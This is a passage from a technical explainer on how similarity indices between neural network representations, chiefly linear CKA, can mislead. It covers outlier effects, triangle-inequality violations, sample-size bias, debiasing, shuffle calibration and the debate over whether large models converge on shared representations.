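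$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,X_c)=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

- $\rho$ is the share of inputs that stay in place.
- $\bar x_S$ is the average activation vector of the inputs that stay in place, so $\|\bar x_S\|^2$ is its squared distance from the overall mean.
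- $\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i\|^2$ is the average squared norm of all the original activation vectors, which equals the total variance.
- PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the activations really use. The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components. PR is 1 if one component has all the variance and $p$ if all $p$ components have equal variance. For the eleven-neuron layers in the previous section it is 1.2.

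The direction $v$ does not appear in the formula. To see why, let $g$ be a list with one entry per input, $\rho$ for those that move and $-(1-\rho)$ for those that stay. After centering, the moved activations are $X+c\,gv^\top$, and their kernel matrix is

$$XX^\top+c\,(Xv\,g^\top+g\,v^\top X^\top)+c^2\,gg^\top .$$

The last term grows fastest, so for large $c$ the kernel matrix is almost a multiple of $gg^\top$. This matrix has rank one, and it records only whether each input moved. CKA then compares the original kernel matrix with that single split:

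$$\frac{g^\top XX^\top g}{\|g\|^2\,\|XX^\top\|_F}.$$

Substituting the values of $g$ gives the theorem.

The product of the formula's first two factors is the share of the original variance that lies between the two groups, so the limit is high if the groups were already far apart and low if they overlapped. The rectangle of four inputs from earlier, with A at (2, 1), B at (2, −1), C at (−2, 1) and D at (−2, −1), shows the full range. Its participation ratio is 25/17, whose square root is 1.21.

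| Inputs that move | Mean of the inputs that stay | Share of variance between the groups | Limit of CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | (2, 0) | 4/5 | 0.97 |
| B and D | (0, 1) | 1/5 | 0.24 |
| A and D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Davari and colleagues also apply the theorem to a single outlier. Take 10,000 inputs whose activations spread evenly over 25 directions, so that the participation ratio is 25, and move one input of average norm. After centering, moving one point has the same effect as moving the other 9,999 the opposite way, so we can set $\rho=1/10{,}000$. The limit is

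$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 1\times\sqrt{25}=\frac{5}{9{,}999}\approx 0.0005 .$$

The two representations agree perfectly on 9,999 of the 10,000 inputs, but CKA is nearly zero. Moving a random half of the inputs gives the same limit on average, because about 1/9,999 of the variance also lies between the groups when the split is random.

However, the point has to move far before this happens. If $r$ is the typical norm (the root mean square), the original kernel matrix has Frobenius norm $10{,}000\,r^2/\sqrt{25}=2{,}000\,r^2$. The rank-one term for a single moved point has norm very close to $c^2$. The two are equal when $c=\sqrt{2{,}000}\,r$, or about 45 typical norms. The table shows the scores as the point moves, assuming it does so in a direction the other activations don't use.

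| Distance moved, in typical norms | Linear CKA | Normalized Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 45 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

Procrustes similarity also falls, but later, because it weights a direction by its variance instead of its squared variance. Mean CCA stays at 1 throughout, since all 25 original directions are still present and mean CCA doesn't depend on their scale.

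A single input 45 typical norms from the rest is extreme, but a group of inputs has the same effect at a much shorter distance. If a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs moves, the rank-one term becomes as large as the original kernel matrix at a distance of $c=r/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}$, where $r$ is the typical norm. With a participation ratio (PR) of 25, this distance is 4.5 typical norms if 1% of the inputs move and 0.9 if half of them do. The theorem is therefore more worrying when two networks separate a sizable group of inputs by different amounts than when one input is unusual.

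The same algebra shows how an outlier can raise the score. As one input moves farther from the rest in both networks, both kernel matrices approach the same $gg^\top$, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of where the other inputs lie. If the same input is 45 norms out in two otherwise unrelated representations of this size, their CKA is about 0.5. This seems to happen in practice. Davari and colleagues cite 2022 work by Nguyen and colleagues that traced high CKA between the later layers of very large networks to a few dominant inputs.

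Another corollary concerns data that a linear classifier can separate. Suppose a hyperplane with normal vector $w$ separates the inputs that stay from those that move, so that $w^\top x\le k$ for the first group and $w^\top x>k$ for the second. If $v$ is at right angles to $w$, then

$$w^\top(x+cv)=w^\top x .$$

The same hyperplane still separates the groups with the same margins for any $c$, and the limit theorem still holds. If the weight vectors of the next layer's neurons are at right angles to $v$, the movement has no effect on that layer, so the network's outputs don't change, however far CKA falls.

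How far CKA falls depends on the groups. Suppose there are ten equally common classes whose averages are equally far from the overall mean and account for half the variance, and the participation ratio is again 25. Moving one class then gives a limit of $\frac19\times\frac12\times5=0.28$. This is low for two representations that the same classifier handles equally well, but it is hundreds of times higher than the limit of 0.0005 for the outlier. Davari and colleagues expect the factors after $\rho/(1-\rho)$ to be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. That part of the argument doesn't work, because shrinking all the activations reduces $\|\bar x_S\|^2$ and the average squared norm equally and leaves their ratio unchanged.

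The theorem covers only the linear kernel. Davari and colleagues expect that simply moving points would lower CKA less with a nonlinear kernel. This holds for the RBF kernel and a single outlier because the entries of the kernel matrix lie between 0 and 1, so moving one input far away can only bring its own row and column close to 0. The other 9,999 inputs keep almost all their influence on the score. Davari and colleagues suggest that a suitable nonlinear transformation could have the same effect on other kernels that moving points has on the linear one, but they don't prove it.

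### Why one minus CKA is not a distance

Another problem arises when comparing three or more networks, because one minus CKA, like one minus any cosine, can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose network P encodes only a feature $a$, network R encodes only an uncorrelated feature $b$, and network Q encodes both. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, so the centered kernel matrices for P, R and Q are $aa^\top$, $bb^\top$ and $aa^\top+bb^\top$. CKA is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ between P and Q and between Q and R, but 0 between P and R. The distance from P to R is therefore 1, while the distances from P to Q and from Q to R add up to only about 0.59.

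| Pair | One minus CKA | Arccosine of CKA |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.29 | 45° |
| Q and R | 0.29 | 45° |
| P and R | 1 | 90° |

By the first measure, going from P to R through Q covers a distance of 0.59, but the direct distance is 1, because P and R have nothing in common.

The arccosine repairs this, because it recovers the angle between the two kernel matrices, and Williams and colleagues prove that angles obey the triangle inequality. They split two vectors, $X$ and $Z$, into a part along a third vector $Y$ and a part at right angles to it. Multiplying out gives

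$$\cos\theta_{XZ}\ \ge\ \cos\theta_{XY}\cos\theta_{ZY}-\sin\theta_{XY}\sin\theta_{ZY}=\cos(\theta_{XY}+\theta_{ZY}),$$

and since the cosine falls as the angle grows from 0° to 180°, $\theta_{XZ}\le\theta_{XY}+\theta_{ZY}$. The proof works in any space with an inner product, including the space of kernel matrices. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses the repaired measure under the name Angular CKA.

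The choice between one minus CKA and the arccosine of CKA matters most when networks are very similar. Williams and colleagues note that the arccosine is nearly a straight line near a similarity of 0 but bends sharply near 1, so they expected violations of the triangle inequality mainly in large collections of similar networks. For small angles, $1-\cos\theta$ is approximately $\theta^2/2$, so one minus CKA behaves like a squared distance. If a network moves 20 degrees from its starting point in ten equal steps in the same direction, one minus CKA is 0.0006 for each step but 0.06 between the start and the end. Adding up the changes between successive versions gives 0.006, which underestimates the total by a factor of ten.

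Taking the arccosine doesn't change which of two pairs is more similar, so it doesn't affect rankings. It doesn't reduce the effect of outliers either. RSA needs a separate check because the usual version uses rank correlations. In the mouse brain data, Williams and colleagues found at least one violation of the triangle inequality for 14 of 1,128 pairs of regions with RSA.

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies the ordinary distance between the two centered kernel matrices, without normalizing them. In the three-network example, this distance is 1 between P and Q, 1 between Q and R, and 1.41 between P and R (in units where each feature's kernel matrix has length 1), so the triangle inequality holds. Unlike CKA, this distance changes if one network's activations all double.

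### Many representations for one function

Even a proper distance between representations may be only weakly related to behavior. Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how weak this relation can be in linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, and its hidden representation is $h=W_1x$. It is much simpler than practical networks because it can only compute linear functions, but we can describe every choice of weights that minimizes its training error.

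Two networks can compute the same function and still have a linear CKA well below 1. Suppose a linear network with one hidden layer has to copy two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 to its output. One solution sets both weight matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, to the identity. Another multiplies the second input by 10 in the hidden layer and divides it by 10 at the output. The outputs are identical, but linear CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.71. With 25 inputs instead of two, CKA would approach 0.2 as the scaling of one input grew without limit.

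If some directions of the input don't matter for the task, the hidden layer can also represent them in almost any way, as long as the output weights cancel their effect. Braun and colleagues sort the optimal solutions by what each solution minimizes besides the training error.

| Type of solution | What it also minimizes | Hidden kernel matrix on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
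| Least-squares | Size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations and output weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of both sets of weights | Fixed by the training data |

To show how much freedom the first two types have, Braun and colleagues chose a task that links items to their positions in a hierarchy. They found an optimal solution whose hidden representations of the items form the shape of an elephant and show nothing of the hierarchy. In the other two types, the hidden representation is unique except for rotations and reflections. The minimum representation norm solution reproduces the hierarchy, so items that are close in the hierarchy have similar activations. The minimum weight norm solution mixes the hierarchy with the similarities between the raw inputs.

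These results show when a comparison of geometry can be informative about function. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance depend only on the kernel matrices, so two minimum weight norm solutions to the same task have a CKA of exactly 1 on the training inputs, while two least-squares solutions may have a much lower one. Braun and colleagues demonstrate this with RSA. They moved networks at random among solutions of one type, which changed the weights but not the function. The RSA score between least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The score stayed constant between solutions of the two more constrained types, but it was imperfect when one network was of each type, even if both computed the same function.

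They found a similar pattern when they used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. Predictions were slightly better on average between networks that computed the same function, but the type of solution mattered more. A least-squares solution often predicted other networks well even when their functions differed from its own, because its hidden layer also carried information irrelevant to its task.

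Whether similar behavior goes with similar representations depends partly on which solutions training favors. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include ones with almost arbitrary representations, so good performance on new data does not guarantee similar representations. Robustness to input noise doesn't guarantee them either, because the extra error from that noise is proportional to $\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$, which depends only on the overall function and is therefore the same for every least-squares solution. With suitably scaled noise in the weights, however, the extra error depends on $\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$, and only minimum representation norm solutions minimize it.

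Weight decay also favors solutions with small weights, so it may make the representations of separately trained networks more comparable. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure toward small weights, whether from an explicit penalty or from gradient descent itself, could explain why networks often end up with similar representations. Their theorems describe the set of optimal solutions but don't model training, so they don't establish that ordinary training finds the solutions with small weights.

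Nobody has a full description of this kind for general nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues checked the noise results on networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They altered the hidden layers without changing the function the network computed, for instance by rescaling or duplicating neurons. Noise in the weights harmed most of the altered networks more than the originals, as the linear theory suggests.

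### What a high score guarantees about decoding

The results so far concern ways in which scores can mislead, but a theorem also gives several of them a positive meaning, in terms of what a later stage could read from the activations. Suppose a task assigns a target number to each input, and a linear readout is trained on each network's activations to predict these targets. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several existing indices measure how well the two networks' predictions agree on average over random tasks. Different indices correspond to different penalties on the readout's weights.

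For linear CKA, the argument takes only a few steps. Let $K$ and $L$ be the centered kernel matrices of the two networks. Under a strong penalty on large weights, the best readout from $X$ has weights proportional to $X^\top z$, so its predictions are proportional to $XX^\top z=Kz$. The other network's predictions are proportional to $Lz$. If the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, then $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]=I$, and the average inner product between the predictions is

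$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Kz)^\top(Lz)\right]=\mathrm{tr}(KL).$$

This is the numerator of CKA. The average squared lengths of the predictions are $\|K\|_F^2$ and $\|L\|_F^2$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Kz,Lz\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|Kz\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Lz\|^2}} .$$

If the readouts have no penalty, the same calculation gives the mean squared canonical correlation, at least for layers of equal width. This helps explain why CKA and CCA disagree. A penalized readout relies mostly on directions with large variance, because it can use them without large weights, while an unpenalized readout can use any direction equally well. Xiong and colleagues give the corresponding result for the centered kernel distance, which measures the average difference between the predictions instead of their agreement.

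A CKA of exactly 1 is a guarantee for every task, since the two kernel matrices are then identical apart from scale. For lower scores, we can ask how badly the readouts might disagree on one particular task. Rescale both kernel matrices to Frobenius norm 1. The squared distance between them is then $2(1-\mathrm{CKA})$, so for any target list $z$ of length 1,

$$\|Kz-Lz\|\le\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{CKA})}.$$

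In the eleven-neuron example, where the networks share only the large direction and CKA is 0.999, the predictions can differ by at most 0.045. For a task that follows the large direction, the predictions have length close to 1, so the two readouts must nearly agree. For a task that follows one of the small neurons in the first network, the first readout's predictions have length 0.01, so the bound allows complete disagreement. The readouts do disagree completely, because the second network contains no information about that neuron. An unpenalized readout could solve the task perfectly from the first network, but no linear readout could do better than chance from the second.

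The guarantee weakens quickly when the variance is spread over more directions. Suppose two layers each have 25 directions of equal variance and share 24 of them. CKA is 24/25, or 0.96, which most people would take as strong evidence of similarity. But if a task depends only on a direction that one layer has and the other lacks, the first supports a perfect readout and the second supports none. The average over random tasks is still high because 24 of the 25 directions are shared.

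Random tasks also differ from most real ones because they assign unrelated numbers to two almost identical photographs of the same cat. The decoding paper leaves other distributions of tasks to future work. For the task that both networks were trained on, the average might be too pessimistic, because training may give the relevant directions a large variance. Kornblith and colleagues found some evidence of this in image classifiers with ten classes. Near the output, two separately trained networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, made up mainly of the largest components. A new task that depends on finer distinctions might rely on directions outside that subspace.

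The theorem also concerns new readouts, trained separately for each network. The networks' own later layers may use the activations quite differently, as in the earlier example of swapping the output weights for "cat" and "dog". If only one task matters, training readouts for that task and comparing their predictions on new inputs is more informative than relying on an average over all tasks. The relevant comparison for the behavior of the networks themselves is between their own outputs.

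## How the number of inputs and neurons distorts a score

The eleven-neuron example assumed unlimited inputs, so unrelated neurons had a correlation of exactly zero. Real comparisons use a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, so unrelated neurons correlate slightly by chance. One chance correlation hardly matters, but two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million pairs between them, and linear CKA adds up the squared covariances for all of them. Squares can't cancel, so the total can be large even if the networks have nothing in common.

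### Two layers of random numbers

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, for $n$ inputs and $p$ neurons. A diagonal entry of the kernel matrix $XX^\top$ is the inner product of one input's activations with themselves. It adds up $p$ squares, so it is close to $p$. An off-diagonal entry adds up $p$ products that are as often negative as positive, so its typical size is only $\sqrt p$ and its sign is random. (Centering changes these values only slightly.)

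CKA multiplies the two kernel matrices entry by entry. The $n$ diagonal entries contribute about $p^2$ each to the numerator, while the off-diagonal products mostly cancel. The squared length of each matrix is about $np^2+n^2p$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p}=\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

The score comes entirely from each input's similarity to itself in both networks. With 1,000 neurons, the score is 0.91 on 100 inputs and 0.09 on 10,000.

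CCA has a similar problem. After centering, each neuron's responses form a vector in a space of $n-1$ dimensions, and the neurons of $Y$ span a $p$-dimensional subspace. On average, a fraction $p/(n-1)$ of a random vector's squared length lies in that subspace. The mean squared canonical correlation between unrelated layers is therefore about $p/n$, and it reaches 1 once $p\ge n-1$, as the invariance theorem requires.

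| Inputs ($p=1{,}000$) | Mean squared canonical correlation | Linear CKA, random numbers | Linear CKA, participation ratio of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

The last column is closer to real layers, whose activations vary mostly along a few directions. For CKA, the participation ratio matters more than the number of neurons. If we shuffle the rows of $Y$ in every possible way and average the scores, the result is exactly

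$$\overline{\mathrm{CKA}}_{\text{shuffled}}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},$$

with both participation ratios computed on the same $n$ inputs. The reason is that shuffling leaves the lengths of the kernel matrices alone, while the average shuffled version of $L$ is the centering matrix times $\mathrm{tr}(L)/(n-1)$. CCA gets no such relief, because whitening gives every direction the same variance.

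*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports simulations of several other indices on unrelated data. PWCCA rose toward its maximum once neurons outnumbered inputs, while SVCCA hardly changed with the number of neurons. Mean CCA peaked when there were as many neurons as inputs, then fell as neurons were added. Dividing by the number of neurons, $p$, would produce this fall, since $n$ inputs give only $n-1$ canonical correlations.

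Chance correlations inflate Procrustes similarity more than CKA in the random example. On 10,000 inputs, normalized Procrustes similarity is about 0.27, three times CKA's score, because it gives more weight to many small correlations.

### What shuffling did to brain comparisons

The bias is worst in neuroscience, where experiments are expensive and each input yields many measurements. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) examined its effect on comparisons between brains and image classifiers. They first compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while a corrected version, debiased CKA, stayed at zero. For unequal widths, the approximation becomes $\sqrt{p_1p_2/((n+p_1)(n+p_2))}$, which rises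 from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range of columns.

Murphy and colleagues then used brain recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. Three participants had seen 720 of the images in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels. Another three had seen 1,854 images while magnetic sensors outside the head recorded their responses (MEG). The researchers ran the same images through two classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, and compared the layers with the recordings in the correct order, with the recordings shuffled, and with random numbers.

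| Recordings | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, correct order | Slightly above shuffled | Small but positive |
| MEG, correct order | Same as shuffled | About zero |
| Either, shuffled | Clearly positive | About zero |
| Random numbers | High | About zero |

Most of the ordinary score therefore had nothing to do with which image the participant was looking at. The bias can also distort comparisons between brain regions. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average and a face-selective region in the left hemisphere only 112, so their null scores can differ. With debiased CKA, Murphy and colleagues recovered the established pattern that early visual regions resemble early layers and later regions resemble later layers. The debiased scores were small, though, and the MEG result could reflect either no match or too much noise to detect one.

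Ordinary CKA was higher for random numbers than for shuffled recordings. Murphy and colleagues suggest that CKA partly reflects a general structure in brain activity, such as a typical fMRI response to seeing any image. A simpler explanation, based on the formula for shuffled data, is that shuffling preserves the participation ratio of the recordings, while independent random numbers have a much higher ratio. Murphy and colleagues also tried giving the random numbers the same mean and variance as each voxel, but this doesn't change their participation ratio much, because real voxels are correlated and the random ones are not.

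### How debiased CKA works

Since the bias comes from comparing each input with itself, the correction is to leave those comparisons out.

1. Form the kernel matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ and set their diagonals to zero.
2. Center each matrix $A$ with a formula that allows for the missing diagonal. For $i\ne j$,

$$\tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}A_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}A_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}.$$

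3. Set the diagonals to zero again and take the cosine between the two matrices, as in ordinary CKA.

The rectangle of four inputs shows how large the effect can be. Input A's similarities to B, C and D were 3, −3 and −5 in the original layer and −12, 12 and −20 after stretching the second neuron. Step 2 turns them into 4.67, −1.33 and −3.33 for the original and −5.33, 18.67 and −13.33 for the stretched version. After this step, the cosine between the full matrices is −0.04. Ordinary CKA was 0.47, which looks like moderate similarity, but its average over all shuffles of these four inputs is 0.49, so the score was no evidence that the layers are similar.

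Debiased CKA uses an estimator of HSIC that Song and colleagues derived in 2007. Kornblith and colleagues used it to correct CKA in an updated version of their paper. The estimator's average over repeated samples of inputs equals the true HSIC, but debiased CKA divides one such estimate by the square root of the product of two others, so a small bias remains. Debiased CKA can also be negative, and it doesn't reduce the influence of a few dominant inputs, because they affect the off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrices too.

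### When the neurons are a sample too

Debiased CKA treats the recorded neurons as the full set. This suits an artificial network, where researchers can record every neuron in a layer. A brain recording covers only a small fraction of the neurons in a region, but researchers usually want to know about the whole region. Sampling neurons creates an error in the opposite direction from the one that debiasing corrects.

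CKA scores are too low when they are computed from a small sample of neurons. The denominator contains $\|X^\top X\|_F^2$, the sum of squared covariances over all pairs of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself. These self-pairs have unusually large values, and they make up 1% of the pairs in a sample of 100 neurons but a negligible share in a population of millions. A small sample therefore makes the denominator too large. The numerator pairs neurons from different networks, so it has no self-pairs and isn't inflated in the same way.

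The two random layers illustrate both errors. If we treat their neurons as samples from two infinite populations, both populations have the same kernel, in which each input resembles only itself, so their true CKA is 1. The estimate is still $p/(n+p)$. With $p = 1{,}000$ neurons and $n = 10{,}000$ inputs, the score of 0.09 is too high by 0.09 for these particular neurons and too low by 0.91 for the populations. Xiong and colleagues use this case to show that CKA can approach different values depending on how fast the number of inputs grows relative to the number of neurons.

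Chun and colleagues proposed a correction in 2025. It replaces the HSIC of a network with itself by an average over pairs of different neurons,

$$\frac{1}{p(p-1)}\sum_{j\ne k}\mathrm{HSIC}_u\!\left(x_jx_j^\top,\;x_kx_k^\top\right),$$

where $x_j$ holds the responses of neuron $j$ and $\mathrm{HSIC}_u$ is the debiased estimator. This makes sense only if the recorded neurons resemble a random sample from a much larger population. In the eleven-neuron layers no two neurons in the same layer correlate, so the correction would leave nothing in the denominator. It also gives up invariance to rotation, because rotating a layer moves variance between the self-pairs and the other pairs.

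### A distance with an unbiased estimator

Correcting every ingredient of CKA can't make CKA itself unbiased. Xiong and colleagues prove this with a simple family of examples. Every neuron in one network follows response pattern $a$. Each neuron in the other follows $a$ with probability $\theta$ and an unrelated pattern $b$ otherwise. The true CKA is

$$\frac{\theta}{\sqrt{\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2}} .$$

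A researcher who samples $p$ neurons from the second network learns only how many of them follow $a$. Whatever score the researcher assigns to each possible count, the average score is a polynomial in $\theta$ of degree at most $p$. The true CKA isn't a polynomial, so the average score can't equal it over any range of $\theta$. The same argument applies to the squared Procrustes distance, which is $2-2\sqrt\theta$ in this example and isn't a polynomial either.

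The squared centered kernel distance avoids the problem because it only adds and subtracts:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)+\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y).$$

Using Chun and colleagues' estimator for the first two terms and the ordinary debiased one for the third gives an unbiased estimate of the whole. Xiong and colleagues also bound its variance. Writing $\varepsilon=1/n+1/p_1+1/p_2$,

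$$\mathrm{Var}\le C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right).$$

The rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space, so complicated inputs such as natural images don't necessarily require vastly more data than simple ones. The bound also helps in planning an experiment. With 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each network, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0201. Ten times as many inputs would reduce it only to 0.0200, but ten times as many neurons would reduce it to 0.0021. Xiong and colleagues recommend using about as many neurons as inputs when both are equally easy to obtain.

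They checked the predicted rate on random networks, trained image classifiers and recordings from two monkeys. The variance of CKA followed no such consistent pattern. They also used small samples to rank the distances between four classifiers and six monkey brain recordings. CKD's rankings were closer than CKA's to the rankings from the full data, probably because CKA also has to estimate the scale of each representation to divide by it.

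However, CKD is sensitive to scale. If we double a network's activations, the CKD between the original and the copy is three times the length of the original kernel matrix, although their CKA is 1. Rescaling both kernel matrices to length 1 would remove this sensitivity, but the squared distance would become $2(1-\mathrm{CKA})$, which has no unbiased estimator. CKD also has no fixed maximum, which makes a single value hard to interpret. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is generally better than other measures. The constant $C$ is too loose to give error bars, so they suggest estimating the uncertainty by resampling inputs and neurons.

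### Calibrating against a null score

Shuffling provides a correction that works for any index. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the procedure as follows.

1. Compute the score $s$ with the inputs in the correct order.
2. Compute null scores from many random shuffles, for example 200.
3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of the scores exceed, counting the original score among them.
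4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. A perfect score remains 1.

Dividing by $1-\tau$ matters as much as subtracting $\tau$. Suppose two layers of 1,000 independent neurons have a true CKA of 0.25. On 100 inputs, the ordinary estimate is about 0.932 and the average null score is 0.909. The difference is only 0.023, but it is a quarter of the 0.091 that remained between the null score and 1. On 10,000 inputs, the estimate is 0.318, the null score is 0.091, and the same calculation gives 0.25 again. (Using the 5% threshold instead of the average makes the result slightly lower.)

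The procedure can also correct for searching through layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 24-layer models give 576 pairs to search and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so deeper models look more similar even if all their layers are unrelated. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't remove this effect. To remove it, researchers can apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, record the highest score over all pairs, repeat this with new shuffles, and use the distribution of these maxima as the null.

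A calibrated score above zero means only that the representations are more similar than they would be if the two networks had been given unrelated inputs. Almost any two networks could score above zero on inputs with obvious features in common. Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if a dataset contains groups of related inputs, such as frames from the same video, the shuffles need to preserve those groups.

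### Do large models converge on one representation?

Calibration changed the conclusion in a prominent debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, even between image and text models, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the language model's capability. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, which raises null scores.

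*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats the comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. Some layers had eight times as many neurons as there were inputs. The paper includes mutual nearest neighbors, an index that measures the average share of an input's 10 nearest neighbors that are the same in both representations. For unrelated representations this share is about 10/1,023, or 0.01, however wide the layers are. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

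| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The paper concludes that models converge on local neighborhoods, meaning which inputs are close to which, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges. It says this doesn't prove that global convergence is absent, and a correlation of 0.45 isn't zero. Repeating the study with many more inputs would test this more directly, because the bias shrinks as inputs are added.

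In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the contrast between local and global similarity. Mutual nearest neighbors is more local than CKA, but it also ignores the size of distances and compares only which inputs are neighbors. To separate these two differences, they built a global index that also ignores the size of distances. They find each representation's minimum spanning tree, the $n-1$ links that connect all $n$ inputs with the least total length, and report the share of links that two trees have in common. After the same calibration, this score still rose with capability. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the trend weakened both locally and globally. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

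There are two reasons for caution about this conclusion. First, the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so much of the "global" agreement may still be local. Second, the test for distances can be extremely strict. You et al. multiply the credit for each shared link by $\exp(-|\log d_X-\log d_Y|/\tau)$, where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the link's rescaled lengths and $\tau$ here sets the tolerance. With $\tau=1$, a link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps 91% of the credit. With $\tau=0.01$ it keeps less than 0.01%, and their strictest setting is a hundred times smaller, so it isn't surprising that separately trained models fail such a test. Both papers nevertheless agree that the rise in uncorrected CKA is poor evidence of convergence.

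A score can also rise with scale for reasons that calibration should not remove. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy datasets. The sample size in their title is the number of training examples, which affects what the networks learn, whereas the number of comparison inputs affects only how well we can measure it. For linear networks with one hidden layer, they derived the correlation $\rho$ between the hidden representations. If $\alpha$ is the number of training examples divided by the input dimension and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the training targets, then

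$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\ \ (\alpha>1),\qquad \rho=\frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \ (\alpha<1).$$

These hidden layers use only one direction, so linear CKA is $\rho^2$. With equal signal and noise, it is 0.03 at $\alpha=0.5$, 0.008 at $\alpha=1.1$, 0.25 at $\alpha=2$ and 0.81 at $\alpha=10$. Similarity is lowest near $\alpha=1$, where the network is just flexible enough to fit the noise exactly. The derivation assumes the two datasets share their principal directions, but its results matched simulations. Umar and Laio found the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on real data, where they measured similarity with a nearest-neighbor index instead of CKA. They also found that networks that performed better on new data weren't always more similar to each other. Cleaner or larger training sets could therefore make models more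 alike even if nothing drives them toward a shared model of reality.

### What to report with a score

"CKA was 0.93" could describe two nearly identical layers or two almost unrelated ones. A reader needs at least the following to tell which.

- The exact index and estimator, including whether it is debiased and whether it corrects for sampled neurons.
- The number and source of the comparison inputs, and the width of both layers. The participation ratios are useful too, since they determine CKA's null score.
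- The average and the 95th percentile of the score after shuffling, and any groups of inputs that the shuffles kept together.
- The number of layer pairs that the researchers compared, and how they chose the ones they report.
- The variation of the score across separate subsets of the inputs. Drawing inputs with replacement can be misleading here, because a repeated input is again compared with itself, which brings back the bias that debiasing removes.

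## Tests on networks where the right answer is known

Debiasing and calibration improve the estimate of a similarity score, but the index can still respond to the wrong kind of similarity. To check for this, researchers need comparisons whose outcome they know in advance. They rarely know what score two ordinary trained networks should get, but they can sometimes say which of two scores should be higher. For example, a layer should resemble the same layer in a retrained copy of its network more than it resembles a layer at the other end of that copy.

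### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues turned this expectation into a test. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they found the layer of another copy that scored as most similar to it, and counted how often the two layers were in the same position. They left out the output layer, so a random guess would be right one time in nine.

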